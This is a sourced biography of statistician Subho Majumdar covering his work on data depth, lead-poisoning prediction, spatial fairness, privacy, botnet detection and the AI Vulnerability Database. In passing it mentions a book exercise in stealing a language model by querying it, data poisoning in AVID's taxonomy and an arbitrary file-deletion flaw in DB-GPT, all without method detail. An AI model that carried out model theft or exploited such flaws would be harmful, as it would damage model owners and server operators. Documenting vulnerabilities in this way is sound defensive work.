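# Subho Majumdar: a professional biography, from statistics to AI vulnerabilities and trust

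## Who is Subho Majumdar, and what did he study?

Subhabrata (Subho) Majumdar is a statistician who works on the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI). He earned his doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 2017, worked in industry from 2018 to 2025, and joined the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore (IIM Bangalore), a business school, in January 2026. Outside his jobs, he helped found the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection of recorded AI failures.

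A machine learning model is a mathematical rule that makes predictions about new cases. A computer sets the rule's adjustable numbers, called parameters, by fitting the rule to example data. Trustworthy machine learning is research on making such models fair, private, explainable, robust and secure as well as accurate. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave.

The dates and titles below are those that Majumdar gives in his *Curriculum Vitae* of January 2026.

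| Years | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Research intern | IBM Research |
| 2017–18 | Postdoctoral researcher | University of Florida |
| 2018–21 | Senior inventive scientist | AT&T Labs Research, the telephone company's research arm |
| 2021–22 | Senior applied scientist | Splunk, a data and security software company |
| 2022–23 | Applied scientist II | Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service |
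| 2023 | Principal machine learning scientist | GEICO, an insurer |
| 2023–25 | Co-founder and head of AI | Vijil, a startup that sells tools for trustworthy AI agents |
| 2026– | Assistant professor, decision sciences | IIM Bangalore |

### Training in statistics

All three of his degrees are in statistics. He took his bachelor's in 2010 and his master's in 2012 at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, holding a national fellowship from the Indian government's science department for the last four years. By autumn 2012 he was a teaching assistant at Minnesota, where he helped to teach courses from introductory statistics up to advanced regression. He won the university's Interdisciplinary Doctoral Fellowship and the statistics school's Martin Award for 2016–17, and a best student paper prize at the International Indian Statistical Association's 2016 conference. (Majumdar lists that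 prize twice, in slightly different words; it looks like a single award.)

His doctoral adviser was Snigdhansu Chatterjee, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Snigdhansu Chatterjee*. Chatterjee's own thesis, at the same Kolkata institute in 2000, was on generalised bootstrap techniques, which measure uncertainty by randomly reweighting the data. Majumdar's main method combines these techniques with data depth. *Feature Selection using e-values* (Majumdar and Chatterjee, 2022), a conference paper drawn from Majumdar's thesis, lists the thesis in its references as *An Inferential Perspective on Data Depth*.

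### Data depth

Data depth is a score for how central a point is within a cloud of data or a probability distribution. With a single variable, a point's depth can be defined as the smaller of the share of the data at or below it and the share at or above it. In the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, three of the five values lie at or below 3, and three lie at or above it, so 3 scores 0.6. The values 2 and 4 score 0.4, while 1 and 100 score 0.2. If 100 is replaced by 1,000, the mean rises from 22 to 202, but the depth scores don't change and 3 is still the deepest point.

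In this sample the deepest point is the median, so depth adds little. Depth is more useful with several variables, where the points have no natural order from smallest to largest and there is no obvious median. Tufts University's *Data Depth Background* defines depth for any number of dimensions and classes it as a non-parametric method, meaning the analyst need not assume a normal curve or any other named distribution.

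There are many depth functions. Majumdar and Chatterjee mostly use Mahalanobis depth, which for a point $x$ and a distribution $F$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is

$$D(x,F) = \frac{1}{1 + (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

With one variable, this reduces to $1/(1+k^2)$, where $k$ is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The mean scores 1, a point one standard deviation away scores 0.5, and a point three away scores 0.1. Because the formula uses the mean and covariance, it lacks the resistance to outliers that the five-number sample shows. Majumdar and Chatterjee accept this because Mahalanobis depth takes much less computation than the alternatives and their method does not rely on that resistance.

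### Feature selection with e-values

A feature is one input to a model, such as temperature in a model of rainfall. Feature selection is the job of finding which inputs matter. The direct way is to try every subset, but $p$ features have $2^p$ subsets, which for 100 features is about $10^{30}$. Majumdar and Chatterjee's method fits one model, the full one with every feature in it, and then scores $p+1$ versions of it. (Their "e-value" has nothing to do with the E-value that epidemiologists use in sensitivity analysis.)

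The procedure starts with the full model's coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature affects the prediction. A different sample would have produced somewhat different coefficients, and the spread of coefficients across possible samples is called the sampling distribution. The bootstrap approximates this distribution by repeatedly giving the data points random weights and recording how the coefficients change. This normally requires refitting the model each time, but Majumdar and Chatterjee use a formula that approximates each new set of coefficients from quantities already computed in the original fit. The procedure produces many sets of coefficients, 1,000 in their experiments.

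The e-value of a model $\mathcal{M}$ is the average depth of its coefficient vectors within the full model's cloud:

$$e(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}\,D(\hat\beta_{\mathcal{M}}, [\hat\beta]).$$

To test a feature, the algorithm sets that feature's coefficient to zero in every vector and recomputes the average. It keeps the feature if the average falls below the full model's e-value and drops it otherwise.

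The paper's example of two features, with true coefficients 5 and 0, shows why this works. If the two estimates are normal and uncorrelated, each with a standard error of 1, the full model's e-value is about 0.46. Zeroing the second coefficient removes noise and pulls the vectors towards the centre of the cloud, so the average depth rises to about 0.66. Zeroing the first puts every vector about five standard errors from the centre, and the average drops to about 0.04. Four times as much data would halve the standard errors, which lowers the 0.04 to about 0.01 and leaves the other two values unchanged. Majumdar and Chatterjee prove that, in general, the chance of selecting exactly the right features goes to one as the sample and the number of bootstrap draws grow.

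The method performed well on finite samples, with some qualifications. In simulated regressions with 500 observations and 100 features, it had the lowest prediction error of the six methods compared. It took 6.3 seconds on average, against 0.4 for the lasso (a standard method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero) and 127.2 for an exact optimisation method. A harder test used grouped data, in which observations from the same group resemble each other, with two real features among nine. With 60 groups of ten, accuracy was 100 per cent. With 30 groups of five, it was 76 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a rival method for grouped data. It reached 100 per cent only after the authors shifted the detection threshold by 15 per cent, having tried several shifts on data whose right answer they knew. Someone with real data could not pick the best shift that way, so 76 per cent is probably the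 better guide to how the method performs on small samples.

The gain is less clear on real data. For Indian monsoon rainfall from 1978 to 2012, the method kept 32 of 35 candidate features under one tuning rule and 26 under another, with maximum temperature and elevation contributing most. The first rule removed few features, although the reduced model's forecasts were less biased than the full model's. When there are more features than observations, a separate screening step must first remove some of them. Majumdar and Chatterjee acknowledge that combining this step with their method works in their simulations but still needs theoretical support.

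The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, when Majumdar was at Splunk. A June 2017 preprint, *Fast and General Model Selection using Data Depth and Resampling*, had already set out the e-value and the fast algorithm.

### Predicting what chemicals do

Alongside the theory, Majumdar did a good deal of applied work, much of it in chemistry. Majumdar lists seven journal articles with Subhash Basak, a mathematical chemist, published between 2013 and 2019. Most concern quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a chemical's biological effect from numbers computed from its molecular structure. Laboratories can use a good QSAR model to screen compounds for toxicity before testing them in experiments.

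Three of the seven articles deal with mutagenicity, a chemical's tendency to cause genetic mutations. Software can compute many structural descriptors for each molecule, usually far more than the outcome depends on, so this is again a feature selection problem. One of the 2019 articles is about selecting the descriptors associated with a compound's passage from the blood into the brain. *Beware of external validation!* (2018) compares ways of checking a QSAR model. External validation tests a model on chemicals that the modeller kept out of the fitting.

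### Lead poisoning in Chicago

His best-known applied study came out of a summer fellowship. In 2014 the University of Chicago's Data Science for Social Good programme (DSSG) assigned four fellows to a project with the Chicago Department of Public Health. In *Predictive Analytics to Prevent Lead Poisoning in Children*, DSSG names them as Joe Brew, Alex Loewi, Majumdar and Andrew Reece, with Eric Rozier as mentor. The resulting paper, *Predictive Modeling for Public Health* (Potash, Brew and colleagues, 2015), appeared at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, and Majumdar was fourth of its ten authors.

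The city could order an owner to remove lead paint only after a child living in the home had tested positive, and by then the damage was permanent. Inspecting all 197,157 older buildings in advance would have taken 76 years and cost $98 million at the staffing levels of the time. The team therefore wanted to rank children by risk so that inspectors could start with those at highest risk.

They had the results of 2.5 million blood tests on roughly a million children from 1993 to 2013, and 120,000 home inspection records. They added building, property-value and census data. Much of the work was linking these datasets. About 12 per cent of the blood-test records had errors in the name or birth date, and only a fifth of the addresses matched the city's list exactly before cleaning.

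The team evaluated the model by imitating real use. They picked a past date, trained the model only on what the department knew by then, and used it to rank the children who were already born and not yet poisoned. This kept the model from using the date of a child's future blood test, which helps to predict the result but is not known when the prediction is due. The team measured success by precision in the top 5 per cent, which is the share of the 2,500 or so highest-ranked children who later tested at or above 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

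Three standard types of model did about equally well on this measure. Details about the particular address helped most, such as the building's age and condition and whether children had been poisoned there before. Using more than about three years of training data did not improve performance further.

Potash and colleagues reported precision in charts. *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning* (Potash, Ghani and colleagues, 2020), a later test of an updated model, gives exact figures. Majumdar is not an author of that paper. The study followed 6,812 Chicago children from low-income families. Among those with a later blood test, 4.9 per cent had raised lead (6 micrograms or more, a slightly higher threshold). The rate was 15.5 per cent among the 5 per cent whom the model ranked highest, compared with 7.8 per cent for a simpler regression. That is a real improvement,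 though the model's top group included only 16.2 per cent of all cases. The updated model also did significantly better than the one published in 2015.

### Did the work change policy?

Majumdar (2025) writes on his website that his "data for good" work "has driven policy changes" at the Chicago health department and other organisations. His employer, IIM Bangalore, repeats this almost word for word in its faculty profile, *Subhabrata Majumdar*, and in its announcement of his arrival, *Dr. Subhabrata Majumdar*.

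There was a policy change, and the evidence is in speaker notes from NCHH's 2019 webinar *Getting Ahead of Lead*. Raed Mansour of the health department explained there that past agreements had not authorized it to use certain variables in statistical models. Its attorney helped amend the health commissioner's powers to cover "the application of data science methods or other analytic model". Mansour co-authored the 2015 study, so he is not a neutral source, but an amendment to written powers is a specific claim that anyone could check.

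Putting the model into practice took longer. In March 2016, Levitt reported in *Predicting Lead Hazards* that inspectors were about to begin inspecting 30 homes a month for a year. That October, the Chicago Department of Public Health (2016) wrote in a brochure that it was still validating the model before rolling it out. In the pilot that followed, the department offered inspections to 478 higher-risk households over twelve months and completed 27, finding lead paint hazards in 20 of those homes. By September 2020, the department had put in place an intervention programme based on the updated model, according to Rayid Ghani, the project's senior researcher (Spice, *Machine Learning Models Identify Kids at Risk of Lead Poisoning*, 2020). This does not establish that any child has less lead in the blood as a result, and in the same month Potash and colleagues called the evidence that proactive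 inspections work "currently incomplete".

The biographies overstate Majumdar's role. He helped to build the first version of a model that other people validated, rebuilt and brought into the department, and none of these accounts credits him personally with the change in the rules. Levitt traces the project back to the summer fellowship but credits the model to Eric Potash and Joe Walsh, two researchers at the University of Chicago. The code for the later version is on the city's GitHub account, where the documentation for *lead model* lists only Potash under "Contributors" and cites the ten-author paper as its reference.

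## How did his jobs in industry lead him to fairness, privacy and security?

Majumdar took up fairness and privacy research at AT&T Labs, alongside commercial work on television and network data. This shift was under way by February 2020, when his slides *Data Science in AT&T* (Majumdar, 2020) listed "fairness, transparency and data privacy research" among the lab's current work. He then moved to Splunk's security research team. He does not seem to have published his reasons for the change in focus.

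### Television viewing at AT&T

According to AI Loves Data's speaker page for a December talk, probably in 2020, he developed "viewership and network modelling methods at scale" at AT&T, and also worked on fairness, bias and privacy.

*Scaling New Peaks* (Majumdar, Paul and Zavesky, 2021), an example of the viewership work, used satellite television records to make highlights videos automatically, on the theory that people rewatch what interests them. For each short segment of a programme, the method computes the percentage of viewers who watched it repeatedly on a digital recorder. It selects the segments with unusually high percentages, joins those that are close together, and adjusts each clip to start and end at a change of camera shot.

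The method chose 17 clips from the Democratic presidential debate of 19 December 2019, 13 of which matched something in at least one of five news outlets' summaries. It chose ten points from the 2019 Wimbledon women's final, and seven of them were among the 15 in ESPN's highlights, so it missed about half of what a human editor picked. Majumdar and colleagues recommend using the method to help editors, which seems right given those results.

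### Managing bias in a large company

Majumdar's first listed paper on fairness is *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications* (Dodwell, Flynn and colleagues, June 2020). In it, he and four other AT&T researchers propose a company-wide system called SIFT. They argue that companies have a responsibility to monitor their models for bias, and they also mention customer loyalty and brand image. Monitoring is difficult because a large company has many machine learning projects and few experts in law, privacy or personnel to check them.

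Under SIFT, each expert writes a guide that answers common questions, such as which data need approval or which measure of fairness applies. Project teams see the relevant parts at each stage, and a manager who decides to proceed becomes accountable for having weighed the risk. The system also keeps a "bias history" of each project, recording what the team found, what it tried and whether that worked. A team building another hiring model, for example, can search these histories before it starts.

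The idea of reusing past cases came partly from computer security. Dodwell and colleagues point to Snort, a program that checks internet traffic against stored signatures of known attacks, and suggest that companies could store knowledge about bias in a similar way. They call their work a "vision paper", so it is evidence of what they proposed, not of what AT&T adopted.

### Bias on a map

A company that places bike stations or phone masts may want to know whether it has neglected certain communities. The usual check compares the areas it chose with those it passed over, treating each area as a separate piece of evidence. But neighbouring areas tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2021), in *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, showed that this can make an ordinary test report bias where there is none.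 (Majumdar did the work at AT&T, but had moved to Splunk by the time this version appeared.)

Their simplest example is a grid of tiles, each marked high or low on an attribute such as income. The numbers they give fit a grid of 16 tiles, eight of each kind. Someone selects six tiles, and the selection fails the bias test if one kind is more than 1.2 times as likely to be selected as the other. A random selection fails 61 per cent of the time, because only an even split of three and three passes, which is a good reason not to use a fixed threshold on six tiles. Now suppose that the six tiles must form a two-by-three rectangle. Because similar tiles sit together, every allowed rectangle has four of one kind and two of the other, so every selection fails, even if the person choosing never looked at income.

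The proposed method first checks whether the service and the demographic attribute both cluster on the map. It uses Moran's $I$, a standard measure of clustering:

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}\;\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(y_i-\bar y)(y_j-\bar y)}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the value in area $i$, $\bar y$ is the average over all $n$ areas, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for areas that are closer together. Two areas add to the total when both are above average or both are below it, so $I$ is high when neighbours are alike. To find out how high $I$ would get by chance, the researchers shuffle the values among the areas many times and recompute $I$ each time. Another test compares how strongly the service and the attribute cluster.

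The adjustment is called eigenvector spatial filtering. It derives broad geographical patterns from the weights, uses regression to subtract whatever those patterns explain from each variable, and then tests for a correlation in what remains. In simulations where the two variables clustered independently, this brought the rate of false alarms below the intended 5 per cent. The test detected real associations about as often as before.

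The main example with real data is Chicago's bike-share scheme. Before filtering, the number of stations in a census tract was significantly associated with the percentage of African American residents (p = 0.007) and even more strongly with median income. After filtering, neither association was significant. The p-value rose to 0.27 or 0.35 for race, depending on the tuning rule, and to about 0.99 for income. The association between race and income remained, so the filter had not erased every pattern in the data.

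This doesn't show that Chicago placed its stations fairly. A safer reading is that these data are not enough to separate bias from geography. If planners had avoided part of the city because of who lived there, that would also produce a geographical pattern, which the filter could remove. Research on spatial fairness treats location as a protected attribute because it can act as a proxy for race or income, according to *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026).

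Majumdar returned to the subject when he co-authored *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time* (Flynn, Guha and colleagues, 2022). The field was still small two years later, when *Spatial Fairness* (2024) referred to only a "handful" of earlier proposals and argued that they fell short.

### Privacy when the answer is not a number

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it at level $\epsilon$ if, for any two databases $x$ and $y$ that differ in one person's record and for any output $O$,

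$$\Pr[M(x)=O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(y)=O].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any given result by at most 10.5 per cent. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives more privacy and less accurate results.

If the answer is a number, the usual procedure adds random noise to it. That doesn't work when the answer is a name, such as the most influential member of a social network. The standard alternative, the exponential mechanism, gives every possible answer a score and picks one at random, favouring high scores. How strongly it favours them depends on the global sensitivity, the most that one change to the data could alter a score in any possible database. That worst case may be nothing like the real data, and then the mechanism adds much more randomness than the real data seem to need.

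*Local Dampening* (Farias, Brito and colleagues, 2020) reduces that randomness by using the sensitivity of the actual database. In its example, a person's score measures how often they lie on the shortest paths between neighbours in a network, and the aim is to keep each link private. Removing one link can change a score by 7.5 in the worst possible network, but by only 3 in a more typical one. Replacing 7.5 with 3 would make the amount of randomness depend on the private data, which could reveal something about that data. So the mechanism also accounts for how the sensitivity would grow if the network changed by one link, two links and so on. In the typical network, one change raises it from 3 to 5.

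The mechanism uses this sequence to rescale the scores. For someone with a score of 6.5, dividing by the global sensitivity gives 6.5/7.5, or about 0.87 units. Under local dampening, the first 3 points count as one unit and the other 3.5, divided by 5, count as 0.7, for a total of 1.7. Larger differences between good and bad answers make the mechanism more likely to pick a good one at the same level of privacy.

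In experiments, the method reduced the error in selecting percentiles by up to 73 per cent and improved the accuracy of decision trees by up to 12 per cent. For finding influential people, it could in the best cases match the older approach with a privacy budget (the total $\epsilon$ used) 100 to 10,000 times smaller. When the local sensitivity is close to the global one, the method reverts to the exponential mechanism and offers no improvement. Users need an upper bound when the local sensitivity is too hard to compute.

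The dblp computer science bibliography lists a conference version from 2020, a longer version in the VLDB Journal in 2023, and another 2023 paper by the same six people on releasing weighted networks privately. Majumdar lists Farias and Brito, both at a Brazilian university, among the people he advised from 2019 to 2021, so the privacy work may have begun before the February 2020 slides.

### A map of the field

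In *An Interpretable Graph-based Mapping of Trustworthy Machine Learning Research*, Derzsy, Majumdar and Malik (2021) tried to measure how the parts of the field are related. They took the titles, keywords and abstracts of 7,328 papers, linked words that appeared in the same abstract, and looked for clusters. Most words about fairness fell into one cluster and most words about differential privacy into another. They suggest this may be because differential privacy is an older subject with more theory behind it.

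Of the 7,107 papers in the general collection, 263, or just under 4 per cent, were about trustworthy machine learning. The overall figure of about 7 per cent is inflated because it includes 221 papers from a specialist conference.

They also built a score to find other papers that might be relevant. They had labeled just over half of the papers it flagged in testing as not being about trustworthy machine learning. They took this as a sign of overlooked connections, but an inaccurate score would produce the same result.

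### Did the air-quality project change UNICEF policy?

Majumdar and IIM Bangalore also credit his work with policy changes at UNICEF's Office of Innovation. The relevant project seems to be the one described in *Towards an Open Global Air Quality Monitoring Platform to Assess Children's Exposure* (Last, Majety and colleagues, 2021). UNICEF's regional offices lacked local pollution data, so UNICEF approached Solve for Good, a non-profit that finds data scientists for such projects. Majumdar was the last of the paper's seven authors and lists two of the others as interns he mentored in 2020.

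The team trained a model on ground sensor readings to predict weekly levels of fine particles in the air from satellite measurements, rainfall and population density. Its median error was 5.6 micrograms per cubic metre, which is large compared with the World Health Organization's annual guideline of 10 at the time. The model was most accurate in Myanmar and least accurate in Ghana, where there was little training data. The team originally set out to study the effect of COVID-19 lockdowns, but had to drop the lockdown data from the model because it varied too much between places.

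The team presented the results to 21 UNICEF scientists and specialists, who suggested improvements. The paper calls the project "ongoing work" and reports no change in policy. UNICEF could have changed a policy later, but neither Majumdar nor IIM Bangalore names one or gives a date, so no public evidence supports the claim. The Chicago lead project has much stronger evidence.

### Finding the servers behind botnets

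Majumdar's 2022 security paper dates from the end of his time at Splunk, but it doesn't seem to be Splunk work. *Network Security Modelling with Distributional Data* (Majumdar and Subramaniam, 2022) lists his affiliations as AVID and Bias Buccaneers, another group he helped to found. Ganesh Subramaniam was at AT&T, and the data came from a telecommunications company. The paper extends *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (Subramaniam, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Majumdar did not co-author.

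A botnet is a group of infected devices that a control server directs, for example to send spam or flood a website with traffic. Most earlier studies looked for infected devices, but an infected laptop still produces mostly ordinary traffic. Majumdar and Subramaniam looked for the control server, since most of its traffic is part of the attack. They used NetFlow records, which give the addresses, size and duration of each connection but not its contents.

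The usual approach summarises each server's many connections with averages and standard deviations, but these overlap heavily between malicious servers and the rest. Two servers can have the same average message size while their smallest and largest messages differ a lot. The new model therefore also uses 20 quantiles of each main measurement, the values below which 5, 10, 15 per cent and so on of the observations fall. Attackers tend to keep control traffic small and regular to avoid attention, so it varies less than ordinary traffic.

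They trained the models on traffic from December 2021 and tested them on traffic from January 2022, with and without the quantiles. Adding the quantiles generally improved performance. In one of the stronger models, the 20 most important inputs were all quantiles, and 14 of them came from outside the middle half of the distribution. A combination of six models caught 83 per cent of the addresses already known to be malicious. Its AUC was 0.95, which means it would rank a randomly chosen malicious address above a randomly chosen address of any other kind 95 per cent of the time.

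Majumdar and Subramaniam's results don't quite support their conclusion that the combination beat every individual model. The combination had an AUC similar to those of the better single models but caught a smaller share of malicious addresses. Neither measure shows how many alarms would be false, which matters a lot when malicious servers are rare. In the planned system, further checks would remove false alarms before the most resource-intensive step, inspecting the contents of the traffic.

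### Twitch, GEICO and patents

Much less is public about his next two jobs, at Twitch and GEICO. The RSA Conference speaker page *Dr. Subho Majumdar* describes him as "the responsible ML lead in Twitch", while his own CV lists his title as applied scientist II. Both could be true, but neither source describes what he built there or whether he managed anyone. For GEICO, only a title and a year are public.

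According to the same speaker page, he had more than 15 patent filings, two of them granted. His January 2026 CV combines the two categories as "20+ filed and granted patents", so the current number of granted patents is unclear.

His website, the speaker page and IIM Bangalore all say he "pioneered" the use of trustworthy AI or machine learning methods in industry. The AT&T papers show he was researching these methods inside a large company by 2020. There seems to be no public evidence of what he introduced at Splunk, Twitch or GEICO.

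### The book

In January 2023, the technical publisher O'Reilly released *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which Majumdar wrote with Yada Pruksachatkun and Matthew McAteer. The book aims to help readers' models "stand up on their own in the real world" (Pruksachatkun, McAteer and Majumdar, 2023). The 300-page book is for engineers and data scientists, and O'Reilly lists its level as "intermediate to advanced".

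The first five of the book's eight chapters cover privacy, fairness, explainability, robustness, and collecting or generating data. The privacy chapter includes an exercise in stealing a language model by querying it, then covers stealing one trained with differential privacy. Other exercises use GPT-2 and similar models, which are now several generations old. Later chapters cover exaggerated research claims, persuading colleagues to invest in trustworthiness, and "trust debt".

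The last chapter of Pruksachatkun and colleagues' book is the closest to Majumdar's earlier work. It includes sections on human oversight guidelines and on sharing lessons across projects, both central to SIFT. It also covers the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws.

The book seems to have no credible independent review. Innovation Vista's *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning · Book Review* has the right title, but it credits the book to three other people and gives its length as 600 pages.

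## What did he help to found outside his jobs?

Majumdar helped to start three groups: the Trustworthy ML Initiative, which hosts talks for researchers; Bias Buccaneers, which ran a contest on bias in AI; and AVID, which collects records of AI failures. The biography attached to his *Introducing AVID v0.1*, from January 2023, says he "founded" all three, but each was a joint effort, and other people led much of the work.

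### The Trustworthy ML Initiative

The Trustworthy ML Initiative began in October 2020, when Majumdar was at AT&T. Its organisers thought the field had become hard to enter. According to the launch notice, newcomers faced "an overwhelming amount of prior work without a clear roadmap", and early-career researchers struggled to get their work noticed.

The main remedy was an online seminar, held every two weeks from 29 October, on subjects such as fairness, differential privacy and robustness. Students could give short talks in the same series as established researchers such as Percy Liang and Cynthia Rudin. The organisers also collected links to courses and textbooks and shared new papers on Twitter.

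The notice lists nine organisers and advisers without separating the two roles: Hima Lakkaraju (Harvard), Sara Hooker (Google Brain), Sarah Tan (Facebook), Majumdar, Chhavi Yadav and Kamalika Chaudhuri (both at the University of California, San Diego), Jaydeep Borkar (Pune University), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State University) and Kush Varshney (IBM Research).

Majumdar was still active in the group two years later. At its symposium he moderated a session of talks by young researchers and led a discussion titled "Are bug bounties the future of Trustworthy ML?" The Trustworthy ML Initiative's programme gives the date as Thursday 27 October without a year, but it must be 2022, the only year when that date fell on a Thursday while he was at Splunk. Each discussant had one slide and 15 minutes, so the discussion was meant to prompt debate rather than present research. His own group had opened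 its first bounty contest a week earlier.

### Bias Buccaneers

A bias bounty is a contest that pays outsiders to find or measure unfair behaviour in an AI system. Twitter ran the first in 2021, on an automatic image-cropping tool. Jutta Williams and Rumman Chowdhury led that contest and then helped to found Bias Buccaneers, according to the group's own account in the OECD's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*. An interview published by the telecoms company Orange also names Majumdar and Ben Colman as co-founders. Colman runs Reality Defender, a startup that detects deepfakes.

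The first contest asked entrants to build a model that would label computer-generated faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rules. Entrants received 15,000 images, only some of them labelled. The scoring rewarded accuracy, similar accuracy across groups (such as young and old faces), good handling of noisy images, and efficient code. The top three prizes were $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000, with another $4,000 for the best model trained without labels.

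This contest did not test an existing product, unlike Twitter's, in which people looked for harms in a tool the company had used. But a good labelling model could help auditors, for example by counting how often an image generator draws older people.

Sources differ on the contest's dates. The group says it opened on 20 October 2022 at CAMLIS, an AI security conference, and was due to last a month. Kucenko and colleagues say it lasted a month and a half, and Orange places it in December. It most likely overran and finished in early December.

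The outcome is less clear. Orange reported prizes of up to $6,000, the advertised top prize, but named no winner. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results and no later contest, and the group's website no longer worked. They searched only in English, in November 2024, so they could have missed something. Still, the group had reported "soft commitments" for at least two more contests in 2023, and if these public contests had taken place, there should be some trace of them.

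Money may have been a problem, since the founders were funding the programme themselves, with some seed money for the first contest. They wrote that a lasting programme would need secure computing, sponsors and dedicated staff. Chowdhury continued to pursue the idea at Humane Intelligence, a separate nonprofit that launched a series of bias bounties in 2024.

In the Orange interview, Majumdar said that businesses have extensive guidelines on AI but "no one knows how to apply them". He blamed engineers' lack of awareness of ethical issues and too little dialogue with management. SIFT, the system he and his AT&T colleagues proposed in 2020, addressed much the same problem from inside a company. A public contest can give engineers practice in measuring bias but does little to improve their dialogue with management.

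Bias bounties haven't caught on so far. Kucenko and colleagues found five programmes, and Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI tool. They list several deterrents, including appearing to admit bias and having to check many weak submissions. They also cite the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which pointed out that companies have less reason to pay for bias reports than for security flaws, because enforcement is weak and the people harmed are often not paying customers. For bias, at least, the answer to the question in Majumdar's 2022 talk looks like no for now.

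### The people behind AVID

AVID was supposed to develop the standards for these contests, which it has outlasted. In its first blog post, *Hello World!*, Kotti Sasikanth, then a master's student in Jodhpur, presented AVID as a community project with "a single taxonomy" of the ways AI can go wrong. A small group built the first website, records and taxonomy over the 2022 holidays, according to AVID's review of 2023. In April 2023 its parent organisation, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), became a recognised US nonprofit.

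The review lists Carol Anderson, Jekaterina Novikova and Will Pearce as leading AVID's activities. Nathan Butters, a product manager at Salesforce, and Brian Pendleton, an AI security researcher, were founding directors of ARVA. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, an ethicist, was an ARVA officer and did much of its work on red teaming and disclosure. Chowdhury and Varshney, Majumdar's colleagues from the two earlier groups, sat on ARVA's board. Majumdar wrote the announcements of AVID's main releases and co-wrote the review, so he was clearly central, but these documents don't show who designed which part.

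AVID's leaders called it a "purely grassroots effort with no deep pockets". In 2023 it won a Magic Grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded joint research on red teaming by AVID and the research institute Data & Society. AVID's review does not give the amount of funding from either source.

### How AVID records a failure

AVID defines vulnerabilities more broadly than is usual in computer security. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, they include both weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and unintentional failures such as demographic bias or poor training data. MITRE ATLAS, by contrast, catalogues deliberate attacks on AI. The AI Incident Database covers failures of AI systems already in use, while AVID also tries to record reproducible details about the model or dataset involved.

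The database contains reports, which each cover one observed failure with evidence, and vulnerabilities, which cover failures that recur. The first vulnerability in the database is gender bias in BERT, an early language model from Google. One report on this bias describes a test in which the model completed sentences, and another describes a test of how it linked professions with gender.

AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types according to how much quantitative evidence they contain:

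- An issue is a qualitative finding from one or a few examples.
- An advisory is a qualitative finding from several incidents.
- A measurement has data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that crosses a threshold or fails a statistical test.

AVID's original taxonomy classifies each record by the problem's effect, a view meant for auditors, and by the stage of development at which the problem matters, a view meant for developers. The effects are grouped under Security, Ethics and Performance. Security covers problems such as data poisoning and model theft, Ethics covers bias and misinformation, and Performance covers accuracy, changes in the data over time, privacy and physical safety. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* lists six stages of development, from understanding the business need, through preparing data and building the model, to deployment.

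### One software flaw in the database

For example, version 0.6.0 of DB-GPT, open-source software for building data applications with language models, had a function for deleting files that did not properly check which file a request named. An attacker could use it to delete any file on the server.

AVID's report on the flaw, AVID-2026-R0010, identifies the developer and the affected system. It classifies the flaw under Security, in the subcategory "Software Vulnerability", at the deployment stage, and includes a code from CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses. The severity score is 8.2 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale in computer security. The score is high because an attacker could easily disable the system over the network without special access, although the attack would not expose confidential data. The report's type is "Advisory", which by AVID's definition should rest on several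 incidents, but the report describes a single flaw.

Any web server that handles file names carelessly could have this flaw, whether or not it runs AI software. The flaw also already had a public record. OSV's *CVE-2024-10830* (2025), an entry in a general database of open-source flaws, has the same description word for word and lists identifiers from two other catalogues. AVID adds its own classification and lists the flaw with other failures in AI systems. This helps someone who wants AI-related records in one place, but it adds no new evidence about the flaw.

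### The 2026 rebuild

AVID's first release, version 0.1, had 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, ranging from biased language models to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car. Majumdar wrote that the database would "expand quickly", but it grew slowly. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the site before the rebuild, with none from 2024.

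In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports and a narrower scope. AVID would now cover only general-purpose AI: open-weight and closed models, developer tools, and the applications and agents that people build with them. The announcement is undated, but the release probably came between 19 February and mid-March 2026. The new material included scans from the first date, and hundreds of later reports are dated mid-March.

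| | Version 0.1, January 2023 | Before the rebuild | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 13 | 40 | 40, kept as older records |
| Reports | 5 | 10 | Up to 742 |
| Scope | All AI and machine learning | All AI and machine learning | General-purpose AI |

The last figure combines 33 reports from earlier years with the 2026 series, which runs to number 709. It is a maximum because the 2026 numbering could have gaps, as the 2025 numbering does. The newest report is from 17 March 2026. Majumdar had promised a release every one or two weeks, but it is unclear how long that pace lasted.

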